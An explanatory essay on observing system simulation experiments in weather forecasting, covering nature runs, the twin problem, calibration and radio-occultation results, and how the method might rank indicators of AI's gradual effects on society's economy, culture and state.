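# Observing system simulation experiments for choosing which indicators of AI's effects on society to collect

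## What is an observing system simulation experiment, and why run one on a society?

An observing system simulation experiment (OSSE) tests a proposed measurement in a computer simulation before anyone pays to collect it. Weather agencies use OSSEs to decide which satellites and instruments are worth building. *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments* (Hoffman and Atlas, 2016) dates the method's current form to the early 1980s. People who want to track the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) on society face a similar choice among dozens of indicators, which are regularly collected numbers about society, because they can't collect them all. Examples include labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers), the AI industry's spending on lobbying, and the number of people who rely on AI for information.

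Money limits how much data can be collected. The Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* (2026) describes years of funding cuts at US statistical agencies and a falling response rate in a key survey by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the country's employment and wage figures. Time is a stricter limit, because a bigger budget next year can't recover answers that weren't collected this year. The economist Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) contains a good example, though he uses it to make a different point. The US Census Bureau began asking businesses about AI in September 2023, when 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods and services. By late 2025 the figure had reached about 10%. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and measured use jumped to about 18%. A researcher who wants a long, consistent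 series has two years of answers to one question and the beginning of a series for another, and can't get a comparable figure for 2021. Some records, such as lobbying disclosures, are archived and can be collected later, but survey answers about people's habits mostly have to be collected at the time.

So someone has to choose which indicators to collect, and we may learn very little from the easiest ones. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* makes this criticism of measures of AI adoption. If everyone uses AI to write code, the adoption figure is the same whether programmers have lost control over their work or are just getting more done.

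### The method in brief

Suppose a teacher wants to know whether a ten-question quiz would show her which pupils understand fractions. She invents thirty pupils and decides what each of them knows. She fills in their answers, with some careless slips and lucky guesses, and gives only the answers to a colleague, who tries to work out which pupils understand. Because the teacher decided what the pupils know, she can check her colleague's judgments exactly, which she could never do with real children. She then repeats the exercise with twenty questions to see whether the judgments improve enough to justify the extra lesson time.

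In an observing system simulation experiment (OSSE), one model run, called the nature run, stands in for the real world. Researchers generate simulated observations, with errors, from this run. They give only those observations to a second model, called the assimilating model, and compare its output with the nature run.

An observing system experiment (OSE) is a related method that uses real data. Researchers withhold an observation they already have and measure how much accuracy they lose. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, uses both methods. It needs simulations because an OSE cannot measure the value of an instrument that does not exist yet. By NOAA's figures, new space-based instruments typically cost more than $100–500 million each, so a simulation is a cheap way to reduce the risk of buying the wrong one. A new survey question costs far less than a satellite, but the same reasoning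 applies, because researchers cannot withhold a data series that nobody has collected.

The colleague's part of the work is called data assimilation, which means combining a model's prediction with new observations, each weighted by its uncertainty. Suppose a forecast put today's noon temperature at 20 degrees, give or take 2, and at noon a thermometer with a typical error of 1 degree reads 23. If the two errors are independent and bell-shaped, the right weights are the inverse squares of the margins (1/4 for the forecast, 1 for the thermometer), and the combined estimate is 22.4 degrees, give or take about 0.9. Statisticians call the belief before the reading the prior and the belief after it the posterior. The reading cut the uncertainty from 2 degrees to 0.9. A thermometer with a typical error of 4 degrees would have cut it only to 1.8, and an OSSE measures differences of this kind.

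A parameter is a number in the model that governs how quantities such as temperature change, for example how fast a house loses heat. Researchers usually can't observe a parameter directly, so they run the model many times with different guesses for it, compare each run with the observations, and give more weight to the guesses whose runs came close. The spread of the guesses before weighting is the prior uncertainty, and the spread after weighting is the posterior uncertainty. In the same way, an indicator could help researchers estimate something about society that no survey asks about.

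### Gradual disempowerment

Which unknowns matter depends on what one is worried about. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a worry that spans the whole of society. It argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any AI system seizing power in a sudden takeover. Critiques of this thesis include *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026).

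Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems serve people as well as they do partly because of deliberate choices, such as how people vote and what they buy, but in large part because the systems have never been able to run without people. Firms need workers and customers with wages to spend. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep their human staff lose out to competitors, and as wages shrink, firms gain less from making what ordinary people want. States need taxpayers, soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that collects its revenue from AI companies and automates its administration has less reason to care whether they cooperate. Culture has depended on people to create it and pass it on, so customs that badly harm their followers have tended to lose them. AI can write, recommend and converse at scale, and the ideas that spread through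 it need not be good for anyone.

Each of these could in principle correct the others. Voters could tax automation, or a cultural backlash could keep human work in demand. Kulveit and colleagues think each can just as easily make the others worse: economic power buys lobbying and shapes public opinion, states write the rules under which firms automate, and culture alters what people will vote for and buy. *Memetic Capture* (2026) restates this as a cycle that begins with culture: misaligned culture leads to misaligned politics, then to misaligned economic regulation, then to faster AI adoption, which damages culture further. Kulveit and colleagues do not single out a starting point. This difference affects which indicators to collect, because a monitor who expects trouble to start in culture would collect different numbers from one who expects it to start in the labor market.

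For monitoring, Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for each system:

- **Economy:** labor share, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and how wealth divides between AI-heavy industries and those that rely on people.
- **Culture:** the share of widely consumed content that AI produces, how common and how deep relationships between people and AI have become, and changes in how culture passes from person to person.
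- **State:** the complexity of legislation (a stand-in for whether people can still understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policymaking and security, and how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes.

They also want researchers to track how the systems affect one another. They do not rank the metrics, so an agency with money for only two gets no advice on which to choose. The list also mixes a standard economic statistic with quantities that have no settled method of counting. The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of this kind in one place, which makes them easier to access but does not settle what to collect next.

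### Coupling strength and loop gain

The thesis depends heavily on how strongly the systems affect each other, and that strength can be expressed as a number. In one loop, for example, labor's share of income falls, so more income goes to the owners of AI companies, who spend some of it on political influence. The added influence weakens labor protection, which lets labor's share fall further.

Every arrow in that story has a coupling strength, a parameter saying how strongly a change in one part of society changes another. Put the three quantities on comparable scales and count every change in the direction that hurts workers. If a one-unit fall in labor share eventually adds 0.9 units of industry influence, the first coupling strength is 0.9. Call the three strengths *a*, *b* and *c*. The loop gain is their product:

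*G* = *a* × *b* × *c*

An initial fall of one unit leads, through the loop, to a further fall of *G* units, then *G*², then *G*³. If *G* is below 1, these additions shrink and the total fall settles at 1/(1 − *G*) units. If *G* is 1 or more, the fall continues until something outside the loop stops it.

Some invented numbers show how sensitive the outcome is to these strengths. With all three at 0.9, *G* is about 0.73 and the original fall eventually grows to 3.7 times its initial size. The tenth trip around the loop adds only 4% of the first shock. If each strength is a sixth higher, at 1.05, *G* becomes 1.16 and the tenth trip adds more than four times the first shock. Estimating any one of these strengths to within a sixth would be very good by economists' standards, yet errors of that size in all three can separate a change that dies out from one that grows. The length of each trip also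 matters, because the same gain is far more alarming if the loop closes in two years than in twenty.

Real societies also contain loops that counteract reinforcing ones. *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies* (2025) describes a reinforcing loop, in which oligarchs use wealth to gain power and so more wealth, and an opposing loop, in which public discontent leads to protests and reforms that reduce their influence. Both can operate at once, so we can conclude very little from the existence of a reinforcing loop without some idea of its gain and the strength of whatever opposes it.

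Nobody knows these strengths for AI and society, and they will be hard to estimate with ordinary statistics. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) lists several reasons: there is usually only one history to study, with no equivalent societies to compare; the observers belong to the system and change it; and the rules can change while they watch. Beyond those reasons, the relevant quantities may all move together. If labor share falls while lobbying rises, income may have bought influence, influence may have lowered wages, or better AI may have caused both.

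Some evidence on how good observations must be to settle a question like this comes from climate science. Kubo and Sawada (2024), in *Predictability of climate tipping focusing on the internal variability*, ran OSSEs on two very simple models, one of the Amazon rainforest dying back and one of an Atlantic ocean current weakening. They treated two parameters in each model as unknown, started from 1,000 random guesses, and tested whether observations made before the tipping threshold could show if the system would tip. In their rainforest example, observations with 20% error were little use, but with 2.5% error the method recovered the parameters and reproduced the tipping. Frequency mattered much less than accuracy, and one observation every 20 years was enough. Prediction became harder when the observations stopped well before the threshold, because observations from a system's stable period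 contain little information about what would destabilize it.

That last result is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch disempowerment early. The second model in these tests had the same equations as the first and lacked only the two parameter values. No model of a society will be that close to the truth, so if anything the tests understate the accuracy required.

### Has anyone run one?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an OSSE that ranks indicators of AI's effects on society. The idea is still a proposal, and any ranking from a toy model of society only illustrates the method.

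The nearest precedent is a flood study, *Socio-hydrological data assimilation* (Sawada and Hanazaki, 2020). It used a model of a community beside a river, which tracks the size of the settlement, its distance from the water, the height of its levees and its awareness of flood risk. In one experiment, Sawada and Hanazaki hid four parameters, one each from the model's equations for economics, politics, technology and society, and tried to estimate them from simulated observations of a single variable at a time. Observing flood intensity helped least, because there is nothing to record in years without a flood. Observing distance from the river was very informative about how fast new properties could go up, the parameter that governs that distance. In many cases, observing one variable improved the estimates of all four parameters. Choosing AI indicators requires roughly the same exercise, with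 labor protection in place of levees.

*Data adaptation in HANDY economy-ideology model* (2019) comes close to an observing system simulation experiment on a society. It applies data assimilation to a stylized model of an economy and its ideology, and uses sensitivity analysis to find the parameters that most affect the model's final state. The sensitivity analysis helps in deciding which parameters to estimate, but the paper does not compare the data one might collect.

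An OSSE for AI indicators would need a synthetic society to serve as the nature run. This model would link the economy, politics and culture, with coupling strengths that its builders set and therefore know. The OSSE would also need simulated indicators, each with an observation operator, the rule that converts the model's variables into the indicator's value, and an observation error, the difference between that value and the quantity the indicator is meant to measure. Lobbying disclosures, for example, cover declared spending and miss other kinds of influence, and the Census Bureau's change of wording shows how a series can jump when the underlying quantity hasn't changed. Finally, the OSSE would need an assimilating model, which starts with only a vague prior for the coupling strengths. Hoffman and Atlas insist that this model differ realistically from the one behind the nature run, because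 two models that are too alike produce overly optimistic results.

Finally, the experiment needs a score for comparing indicators. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (Hu, Dance and colleagues, 2023) describes several that weather researchers use, including the reduction in variance (the square of the give-or-take margin) and the reduction in entropy, a more general measure of uncertainty. For disempowerment, a natural target is the loop gain, *G*. The best indicator is then the one whose simulated readings narrow the posterior for *G* the most.

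Hoffman and Atlas also require proof that existing observations are about as useful in the simulation as in the real world. For a society, this is the hardest requirement to meet. Weather researchers can get this proof from OSEs, by withholding real data and checking the forecasts against the actual weather. Social scientists could withhold labor share data from a model of the past few decades, but for most of the AI indicators there is hardly any past data to withhold.

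## How do weather researchers run one?

Most of the work in an OSSE goes into making the simulated world realistic enough for the results to be meaningful. The system that NOAA built around a NASA nature run, described by Hoffman and Atlas, illustrates each step.

### The nature run

NASA's nature run, the G5NR, simulates the world's weather from May 2005 to June 2007. Its model divides the atmosphere into almost 900 million cells, each about 7 km across, in 72 layers. The simulation took NASA's computers just over 75 days. The model saved its output every 30 simulated minutes, producing nearly 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) of data.

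The model started from real conditions and then ran freely, with no weather observations to correct it. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, the simulated weather soon stopped resembling the real weather of those years. For instance, a major hurricane comes ashore on the Gulf Coast on 11 September 2006 in the G5NR, but none did in reality. This is acceptable because a nature run only has to match the real atmosphere's statistics, such as how strong storms get, how long they last and where they form, as Masutani, Schlatter and colleagues explain in *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, a guide to the method. Researchers leave out the first two or three weeks, which still contain traces of the real weather.

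They could instead use a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that a model produces by assimilating historical observations. Masutani and colleagues advise against it. Each batch of observations shifts the reconstruction slightly, creating jumps that atmospheric physics would not produce. The reconstruction can also inherit biases from the instruments that made the observations.

A nature run has to be realistic in the ways that matter for the instrument being tested. For example, a much-studied proposed instrument, the Doppler wind lidar, is a satellite laser that measures wind from the light that air and drifting particles scatter back. Thick cloud blocks the beam, so a nature run with the wrong clouds gives the lidar the wrong number of readings. Researchers at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP) checked the clouds in an older nature run before they tested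 lidars on it. They found too little low cloud over the oceans and too much over snow, and corrected both. A synthetic society would need the same kind of check. If it simulated the labor market realistically but politics only crudely, it might be good enough to test wage statistics but not lobbying disclosures.

### Simulated observations and their errors

Researchers have to simulate both the proposed instrument and every instrument already in use, including weather balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites. If they left out the existing ones, the new one would seem to add information that forecasters already have. Even a poor instrument looks excellent compared with no data at all, because a model run without observations bears no resemblance to the actual weather after about 15 days. Masutani and colleagues note that a new instrument usually brings only a small improvement when added to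 everything forecasters already collect.

To simulate existing instruments, NOAA's system takes the times and places of real reports and looks up the G5NR's weather there. This shortcut fails when the weather affects where observations come from. Ships avoid storms, but the G5NR's storms are in different places from the real ones, so a real ship's route may run through one. Hoffman and Atlas want future systems to work out the locations from first principles. They also expect that some OSSEs will need to simulate reports from cars, phones and social media, which depend on what people choose to do. Surveys of AI use would have the same problem, since people who rely heavily on AI may be more or less willing than others to answer.

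To turn the model's variables into a reading, the observation operator sometimes only has to interpolate between grid points. In other cases it does more: if the model tracks relative humidity and the instrument measures all the water vapor above a point, the operator has to convert the humidity into an amount of water and add it up from the ground to the top of the atmosphere. In simplified form, a simulated observation *y* is

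*y* = *H*(*x*) + *e*(representativeness) + *e*(measurement)

where *x* is the state of the nature run and *H* is the observation operator. Measurement error comes from the instrument and the processing of its data. Representativeness error comes from a mismatch between what the instrument samples and what the model describes. A balloon's thermometer responds to the air right beside it, for example, while a G5NR cell holds one average temperature for an area 7 km across. Together the two make up the observation error.

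Researchers have to add errors to the simulated readings, because readings taken straight from a nature run are more accurate than real ones. NOAA's previous OSSE system added no errors to its simulated balloon, ship and aircraft readings. The G5NR system adds both random errors and biases. Biases matter because averaging many readings reduces random errors but not a bias they share.

The operator can also hide errors. A satellite measures radiation, so its operator is a formula that converts the model's temperature and humidity into radiation. If researchers use the same formula to simulate the satellite's readings and to interpret them, the formula's mistakes cancel out and the satellite looks more informative than it is. Using two different formulas helps, though Hoffman and Atlas warn that it doesn't guarantee realistic errors.

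### Two runs and a score

In NOAA's system, the assimilating model is a version of the one that the US weather service used for its global forecasts. Every six hours, the system compares a new six-hour forecast with the simulated observations from around that time and moves the forecast toward them, giving less weight to whichever is more uncertain. It estimates the forecast's uncertainty by running 80 slightly different versions and measuring their spread. The corrected state, which forecasters call the analysis, is the starting point for the next six-hour forecast.

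Researchers run this cycle twice. The control run receives simulated data from existing instruments only, and the experimental run receives the same data plus the proposed instrument's. They start longer forecasts from both and compare them with the nature run. A common score is the root-mean-square error: square the error at each point, take the average, then take the square root. If the control's three-day temperature forecasts had an error of 2.0 degrees and the experimental run's had 1.9, the instrument would have cut the error by 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

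Whether an instrument looks useful can depend on how forecasts are scored. When NCEP tested wind lidars, the lidars did little to improve the traditional score, which is based on the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 km up. The team judged them mainly on north–south winds, because these show more about individual weather systems.

An OSSE's result also depends on how well the assimilating model can use the data. *Use of Observing System Simulation Experiments in the United States* (Zeng, Atlas and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from real forecasts. In 2018, satellite readings affected by cloud and rain had no measurable benefit in NCEP's system, but they were the most valuable observations of all in the more advanced European one. A good instrument can therefore score low in an OSSE because the model cannot yet use its data. An indicator could score low for the same reason if the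 model of society cannot make good use of it.

### The twin problem

The earliest OSSEs date from the 1960s and early 1970s. According to *Core Science Keynote on Observing System Simulation Experiments* (Atlas, 2017), they helped set the data requirements for the international Global Atmospheric Research Program. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (Diggikar, Halem and Raman, 2026) describes one from 1969, in which the meteorologist Jule Charney and his colleagues used a model with just two layers to generate a 170-day weather history. They then inserted temperatures from that history into a 60-day run to see whether the run's winds would move toward those in the history. The winds did, which suggested that forecasters could learn a lot about wind from satellites that measured only temperature.

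Charney's team, like many early researchers, used the same model to create the simulated truth and to recover it from observations. This arrangement is called an identical twin. Real forecasts go wrong because they start from the wrong conditions and because the model gets some of the physics wrong. An identical twin leaves out the second source of error, which is large, because the forecasting model has exactly the same physics as the simulated world. Once observations correct the starting conditions, the forecast stays close to the truth for much longer than a real one would, so researchers overestimate forecast skill.

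Identical twins can also make an instrument look less useful than it is. Suppose a model's real six-hour forecasts are typically 2 degrees out, while an identical twin's are only 1 degree out because its physics is perfect. A thermometer with an error of 1 degree would reduce the real forecast's typical error from 2 degrees to 0.9, but the twin's only from 1 to 0.7. Masutani and colleagues point out that a few observations may be enough to correct an identical twin, so further data adds little. This can lead researchers to undervalue satellites that cover the whole globe and any instrument whose main benefit is to correct the model's own mistakes. Researchers can't fix the problem by marking down every result, because the error can go either way.

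Concern about this shaped the method developed in the early 1980s, which uses a different model for each role and checks the simulation against real data. In 1985 Atlas and colleagues reported that OSSEs had exaggerated the value of satellite temperature readings, and researchers suspected that the two models were too alike. In a 1986 review, Arnold and Dey recommended replacing identical twins with fraternal twins, in which the models differ, but by less than a forecast model differs from the real atmosphere. Masutani and colleagues later thought other explanations for the 1985 result were perhaps more plausible. The simulated errors were too simple, the simulation may have put too little cloud in the satellites' way, and the assimilating system was given the errors' exact statistics, which nobody knows in practice. An OSSE with two different models can still have all of these faults.

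NOAA's researchers tested their own pair of models by starting the assimilating model from the G5NR's conditions and measuring how quickly its forecasts drifted from the G5NR. They compared this with how quickly its real forecasts drift from real weather. The model predicted the G5NR slightly better than it predicts real weather, but Hoffman and Atlas concluded that the difference was too small to cause a twin problem.

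The same nature run, the G5NR, is riskier for NASA because NASA's assimilating model belongs to the same family as the model that produced it. In a NASA overview also titled *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, Privé and Errico compared this "fraternal twin" setup with an identical twin, which uses the same model in both roles, and with a pair of unrelated models. Outside the tropics, the fraternal twin's forecast errors were closer to those of the unrelated pair than to those of the identical twin. In the tropics, the results were mixed.

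### Calibration against real data

To check that existing instruments behave the same way in the simulation as in reality, researchers begin with the gap between each observation and the short forecast made just before it. Weather services record these gaps every day. If the observation's error and the forecast's error are unrelated, their variances add up:

variance of the gap = variance of the observation error + variance of the forecast error

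Suppose the gaps between forecast and observed balloon temperatures have a variance of 2.25 in reality, but only 1.44 with error-free simulated balloons. Researchers add random errors with the missing variance of 0.81, or a typical error of 0.9 degrees. These errors make the next forecasts slightly worse, which changes the gaps again, so researchers repeat the adjustment until the two variances match. This takes very little time for random errors, and one round was enough for the balloons in the G5NR system. Biases are harder because a consistent gap may come from the instrument or the model, and researchers can easily attribute it to the wrong one.

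Even a perfect match doesn't show that each error is realistic, because it fixes only the sum of the model's forecast error and the instruments' error. If the assimilating model is too good at forecasting the nature run, this procedure will compensate by making the simulated instruments too inaccurate, and the gaps will still look right. Privé and Errico say that the number of observations is easy to match, the gaps are fairly easy because researchers control the simulated observations, and the size of the corrections that the observations cause is harder. They consider it impossible to calibrate the skill of longer forecasts without changing the model itself.

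A more demanding check compares the OSSE with an OSE, which withholds real data. NCEP's researchers withheld balloon winds, balloon temperatures and readings from a family of satellite instruments called TOVS, one at a time, from both real and simulated forecasts. Balloon winds mattered most in both, but in the Southern Hemisphere, losing TOVS damaged the real forecasts much more than the simulated ones.

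To find out why, they ran eight experiments that covered every combination of real or simulated weather, constant or changing sea temperatures, and forecasts with or without TOVS. They traced the mismatch to the sea temperatures, which the nature run had held constant. Real sea temperatures change and TOVS picks up some of the change, so it helped more with real weather than with simulated weather. Anyone building a synthetic society could make the same mistake. If the model held public attitudes to AI constant, for example, a survey of those attitudes would look almost useless.

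Hoffman and Atlas describe a stricter test, the reality-to-simulation validation. It uses the first days of the nature run, when the simulated weather is still close to the real weather. Researchers start an OSE with real data from conventional instruments some time before the nature run begins. On the day the nature run begins, the OSE continues and an OSSE branches off from it, using simulated data from the same instruments. If the two separate, the simulated data are probably wrong. Researchers then add one more type of instrument at a time to both and check that it improves both by nearly the same amount.

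If a difference remains, they can use it to scale the prediction:

expected real benefit = OSSE benefit of the new instrument × (OSE benefit of an existing instrument ÷ OSSE benefit of the same existing instrument)

If withholding balloon data makes forecasts 4% worse in reality and 5% worse in the simulation, a simulated benefit of 2% for a proposed instrument is scaled down to 1.6%. This assumes that the simulation exaggerates the benefits of both instruments equally, which isn't always true. In NCEP's results, a ratio from balloon winds would not have corrected the error for TOVS. Privé and Errico suggest calibrating a new type of observation against a similar existing one where possible.

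Researchers cannot repeat all of this every time a model changes. Masutani and colleagues say that pursuing perfect calibration would use up all their resources, and that many OSSEs have had no calibration. In *Role of OSSEs*, Atlas and Hoffman (2019) list four questions to ask about any such study, including whether it will finish soon enough to be useful. Privé and Errico advise against running an OSSE if researchers cannot model the phenomenon, simulate the new observations or assimilate them.

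### Simpler versions and a related method

Zeng and colleagues describe two smaller tests that NASA uses for questions that don't need the full procedure. A sampling OSSE tests whether an instrument would measure often enough, and in enough places, to answer a particular scientific question. A retrieval OSSE measures how much the instrument's readings reveal about the quantity of interest, such as how precisely temperature can be estimated from a measurement of radiation. Researchers can also use the retrieval results to set realistic errors in a full OSSE. Both tests are easy to apply to indicators. The first could compare a yearly survey with a monthly one, and the second could measure how much lobbying disclosures reveal about political influence.

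Other versions save effort by looking at individual events. A quick OSSE applies the usual method to a single case, such as one hurricane. A historical OSSE, which the US Naval Research Laboratory has explored, keeps the real observations from a past event and uses a second model to simulate only the new instrument's data, so researchers don't have to simulate the whole existing network. Zeng and colleagues caution against using either kind to decide what to build, because an instrument that improves forecasts of one storm may improve them little over a whole season.

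A related technique, forecast sensitivity to observations, estimates how much each observation helped or harmed a forecast. In the usual version, researchers compare a forecast that starts just before a batch of observations arrives with one that starts just after. They then work backward through the model to divide the change in error among the observations. This covers all the instruments at once, whereas an OSE needs a separate run for each instrument it withholds. The usual version relies on a linear approximation, so it only works for forecasts of a day or two. A variant uses many parallel forecasts instead. Researchers at the University of Maryland used this variant to find the most harmful 10% of observations, and removing them improved forecasts considerably.

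This technique can only assess observations that a system already contains, so it can judge a proposed instrument only inside an OSSE, where that instrument's observations are simulated. It also shows what each of the other simulated instruments contributes, which helps when instruments overlap. If two instruments provide nearly the same information, withholding either one does little harm, so a researcher who relied only on withholding tests might wrongly drop both.

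### OSSEs with machine-learned weather models

Machine-learned weather models are trained on past weather data instead of solving equations for the physics, and they run much faster than conventional models. Diggikar and colleagues tested whether four of them could be useful in OSSEs. They let each model run freely for 30 days, until its forecast no longer resembled the real weather. For the next 30 days they replaced its temperatures with the true ones every six hours and checked whether its winds improved too, much as Charney's team had done in 1969. They ran similar tests inserting winds or pressure patterns.

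On average, errors in the variables they had not inserted fell by 52% in Prithvi WxC, the best model, 46% in Aurora, 43% in FourCastNet V2 and only 21% in GraphCast. GraphCast also failed when it received correct temperatures at all 37 of its levels, producing winds of nearly 1,900 meters per second near the South Pole, over five times the speed of sound. Leaving out the top 11 levels fixed the problem. The inserted temperatures were perfect, so the failure came from how the model responded to them.

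Each 60-day run took 30 minutes to two hours, so researchers could test far more designs than they can with conventional models. But the test was much simpler than a full OSSE. Diggikar's team overwrote the model's values instead of weighting them by uncertainty, and each experiment started from a single date. Most of the inserted data had no errors, although adding realistic ones made little difference in the three models they tried. The truth for each model was also the same reanalysis it had been trained on. This raises a concern similar to the twin problem, since a model may respond well to data simply because they resemble its training data. The team designed a check using a different reanalysis but did not include its results.

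Other researchers are using machine learning for parts of the procedure. *Deep-Learned Observation Operators for Artificial Intelligence Weather Forecasting Models* (2026) trains neural networks to act as the observation operator for a satellite microwave sensor. *Drift Field Net* (2026) instead uses an OSSE to help a machine-learning system reconstruct ocean movements, because a simulated ocean provides both the observations and the correct answers.

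Researchers still run conventional OSSEs alongside this work. NASA's 2026 research posting *Enhancing Earth Observation and Numerical Weather Prediction through a Next-Generation OSSE Framework* was for someone to work with new nature runs at a resolution of about a kilometer. NOAA's *Laying the Foundation* describes how the agency uses OSSEs early in satellite design, and reports one where adding instruments in a new orbit improved forecasts over much of the globe.

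### The US legal requirement

A 2017 U.S. law, now in the U.S. Code under the heading *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, requires NOAA to assess the value of observing systems with OSSEs or other quantitative methods. NOAA must run OSSEs before it acquires any major observing system with a lifetime cost above $500 million or buys any major new commercial data above the same threshold, and it must publish the results. The law also required two specific OSSEs. The first, due within 30 days, covered satellites that infer temperature and humidity from how the atmosphere bends GPS-type signals. The second, due within 120 days, covered a ring of high-resolution infrared sensors in geostationary orbit. Zeng and colleagues report that NOAA met both deadlines. In February 2026, Senator Ted Cruz and seven colleagues introduced the *Weather Research and Forecasting Innovation Reauthorization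 Act of 2026*, which would renew the 2017 law and includes a section on OSSEs.

OSSEs have stopped at least one purchase. Zeng and colleagues describe a proposal that would have required NASA and NOAA to spend $150 million each on a particular type of data. The two agencies ran a joint OSSE to find out how good the data would need to be to improve forecasts. They concluded that the data could not meet the minimum requirements and that buying it was not in the national interest.

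Zeng and most of the other contributors to the 2020 review had served on a task force for NOAA's Science Advisory Board. The review makes five recommendations. It calls for agencies to coordinate their research, for faster development of OSSEs that cover the oceans, ice and land as well as the air, and for planners to allow for the weaknesses of current assimilation systems. It also suggests new uses for OSSEs, such as deciding how many icebreakers NOAA needs for observing sea ice.

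The last recommendation is to extend OSSEs to effects on society. Existing OSSEs mostly treat an error over empty ocean the same as an equally large error over a city. Zeng and colleagues propose adding social systems and the built environment to the models, so that researchers could estimate how better weather information would affect lives and property. The instruments would still observe the weather, and society would only use the forecasts. An OSSE for AI indicators would go further, because researchers would also observe society.

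## Have its predictions come true?

Checking an OSSE requires building the instrument and comparing its effect on real forecasts with its effect in the simulation. The two are seldom directly comparable, because years pass between the simulation and the launch, and by then engineers may have changed the instrument and forecasters may have changed their models. The most direct check so far involves an instrument that was already in use. Researchers had simulated the effect of giving forecasters up to about ten times as many of its readings, and in 2022 there were enough real readings to test the lower part of that range.

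### Radio occultation

Radio occultation measures the atmosphere using signals from GPS and other navigation satellites. A receiver on a low-orbiting satellite picks up a signal as the navigation satellite rises or sets behind the Earth. The air bends the signal by an amount that depends on the air's temperature, pressure and humidity. Each rising or setting yields one profile, a column of readings from the upper atmosphere down toward the ground. In *Radio Occultation Modeling Experiment (ROMEX)*, Anthes, Marquardt and colleagues (2024) report that these profiles usually rank among the five most useful kinds of data for global forecasts. In 2023 the main US and European forecasting systems used between 10,000 and 14,000 profiles a day.

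In *Experiments with large number of GNSS-RO observations through the ROMEX collaboration*, Bowler and Lewis summarize two simulation studies of how many more radio occultation profiles would be worth having. In 2013 Harnisch and colleagues used an ensemble of data assimilations, a method related to the OSSE but without an independent nature run. They ran slightly different assimilations side by side, added simulated profiles and measured how much the spread between the assimilations shrank. The benefit was still growing at 128,000 profiles a day, the most they tried, but 16,000 a day gave about half the benefit of 128,000. In 2022 Privé and colleagues ran a full OSSE with up to 100,000 profiles a day. Extra profiles were still helping at that number, but the gains slowed after 50,000, and the team guessed that they might stop at around 150,000.

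Bowler and Lewis would expect the OSSE to be the more reliable of the two because its nature run came from a separate model. But according to Anthes and colleagues, both of the OSSE's models were versions of NASA's GEOS, so they were not fully independent. This fraternal-twin setup can make results too optimistic.

The answer mattered because the international body that coordinates weather satellites has a long-term goal of 20,000 profiles a day, and Bowler and Lewis put the number available at about 13,500. Anthes and colleagues expected the supply to fall before 2030 because a major group of satellites was nearing the end of its life and no government had planned a replacement. Private companies were also collecting profiles that nobody bought.

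ROMEX, an international project, gathered nearly all the profiles that governments and companies had collected from September to November 2022, about 35,000 a day. Weather centers could then run OSEs with almost three times the usual volume of real data.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues, in *Impact Study of Increased Radio Occultation Observations during the ROMEX Period*, ran the test for September 2022 with the US global forecast model. Their four runs differed only in the number of profiles: none, 8,000, 20,000 or 35,000 a day. They compared six-hour forecasts with weather-balloon readings. At a height of about 12 km, the typical temperature error fell as follows, relative to the run with no profiles:

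| Real profiles a day | Reduction in error | Gain per 1,000 profiles added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 3.2% | 0.40 points |
| 20,000 | 5.3% | 0.18 points |
| 35,000 | 6.8% | 0.10 points |

Each doubling adds about 1.7 points, which is why researchers call the gains logarithmic. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for wind and humidity and at other heights. They saw no consistent sign of saturation, and the benefits lasted up to five days, the length of their longest forecasts.

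These numbers also allow a rough check on the 2013 study. If the same curve continued to 128,000 profiles, the error reduction there would be about 10%, and 16,000 profiles would provide about half of that, 4.9%, which is very close to what Harnisch and colleagues predicted. This is weak support, though, because the check uses one variable at one height, and the two studies measured benefit differently. The check also extends the curve far beyond the real data, which stop at 35,000 profiles a day. ROMEX therefore can't show whether gains slow after 50,000, as Privé and colleagues found, or whether saturation comes before 100,000.

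The gains may also be somewhat too large, because Zhang and colleagues left out two important groups of satellite instruments that forecasters normally use.

### The bias that the simulations missed

The score in the table is a standard deviation, which measures how much errors vary and ignores any constant bias. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra profiles did introduce a bias, making the forecasts too warm above about 20 km. At those heights in the middle latitudes of the Southern Hemisphere, the run with 35,000 profiles did worse than the run with 20,000.

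The problem was much worse at the Met Office, the UK's weather service, where forecasts deteriorated overall when Bowler and Lewis added all the ROMEX data to their system. The cause was a tiny mismatch between about 7 and 30 km up, where the observed bending averaged about 0.05% less than the model predicted. Forecasters trust these readings more than almost any others, so with 35,000 profiles a day the system adjusted strongly to match them. It did so by lowering the air pressure throughout the column below, which made the forecasts nearer the ground less accurate.

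Bowler and Lewis confirmed this by altering the observations. Raising every reading by 0.05% roughly halved the shift in the forecasts, and a 0.1% increase removed it. They then made a similar correction inside the observation operator, reducing one of its constants by 0.05% and another by 3.5%. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for either change and chose the values to make the averages match. With these and some smaller adjustments, the extra profiles improved the forecasts.

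Even then, the best overall result came from 20,000 profiles a day, and 35,000 did slightly worse. The 20,000 profiles came from a selected group of satellites rather than a random sample, so this result alone doesn't show that forecasts stop improving at a small fraction of the predicted number. When Bowler and Lewis tested another set of about 20,000 from a different mix of satellites, the forecasts were clearly worse. They concluded that the full dataset probably included profiles that were less useful to their system, or even harmful. The simulation studies had examined how many profiles forecasters need, but the Met Office's results also depended on which satellites the profiles came from.

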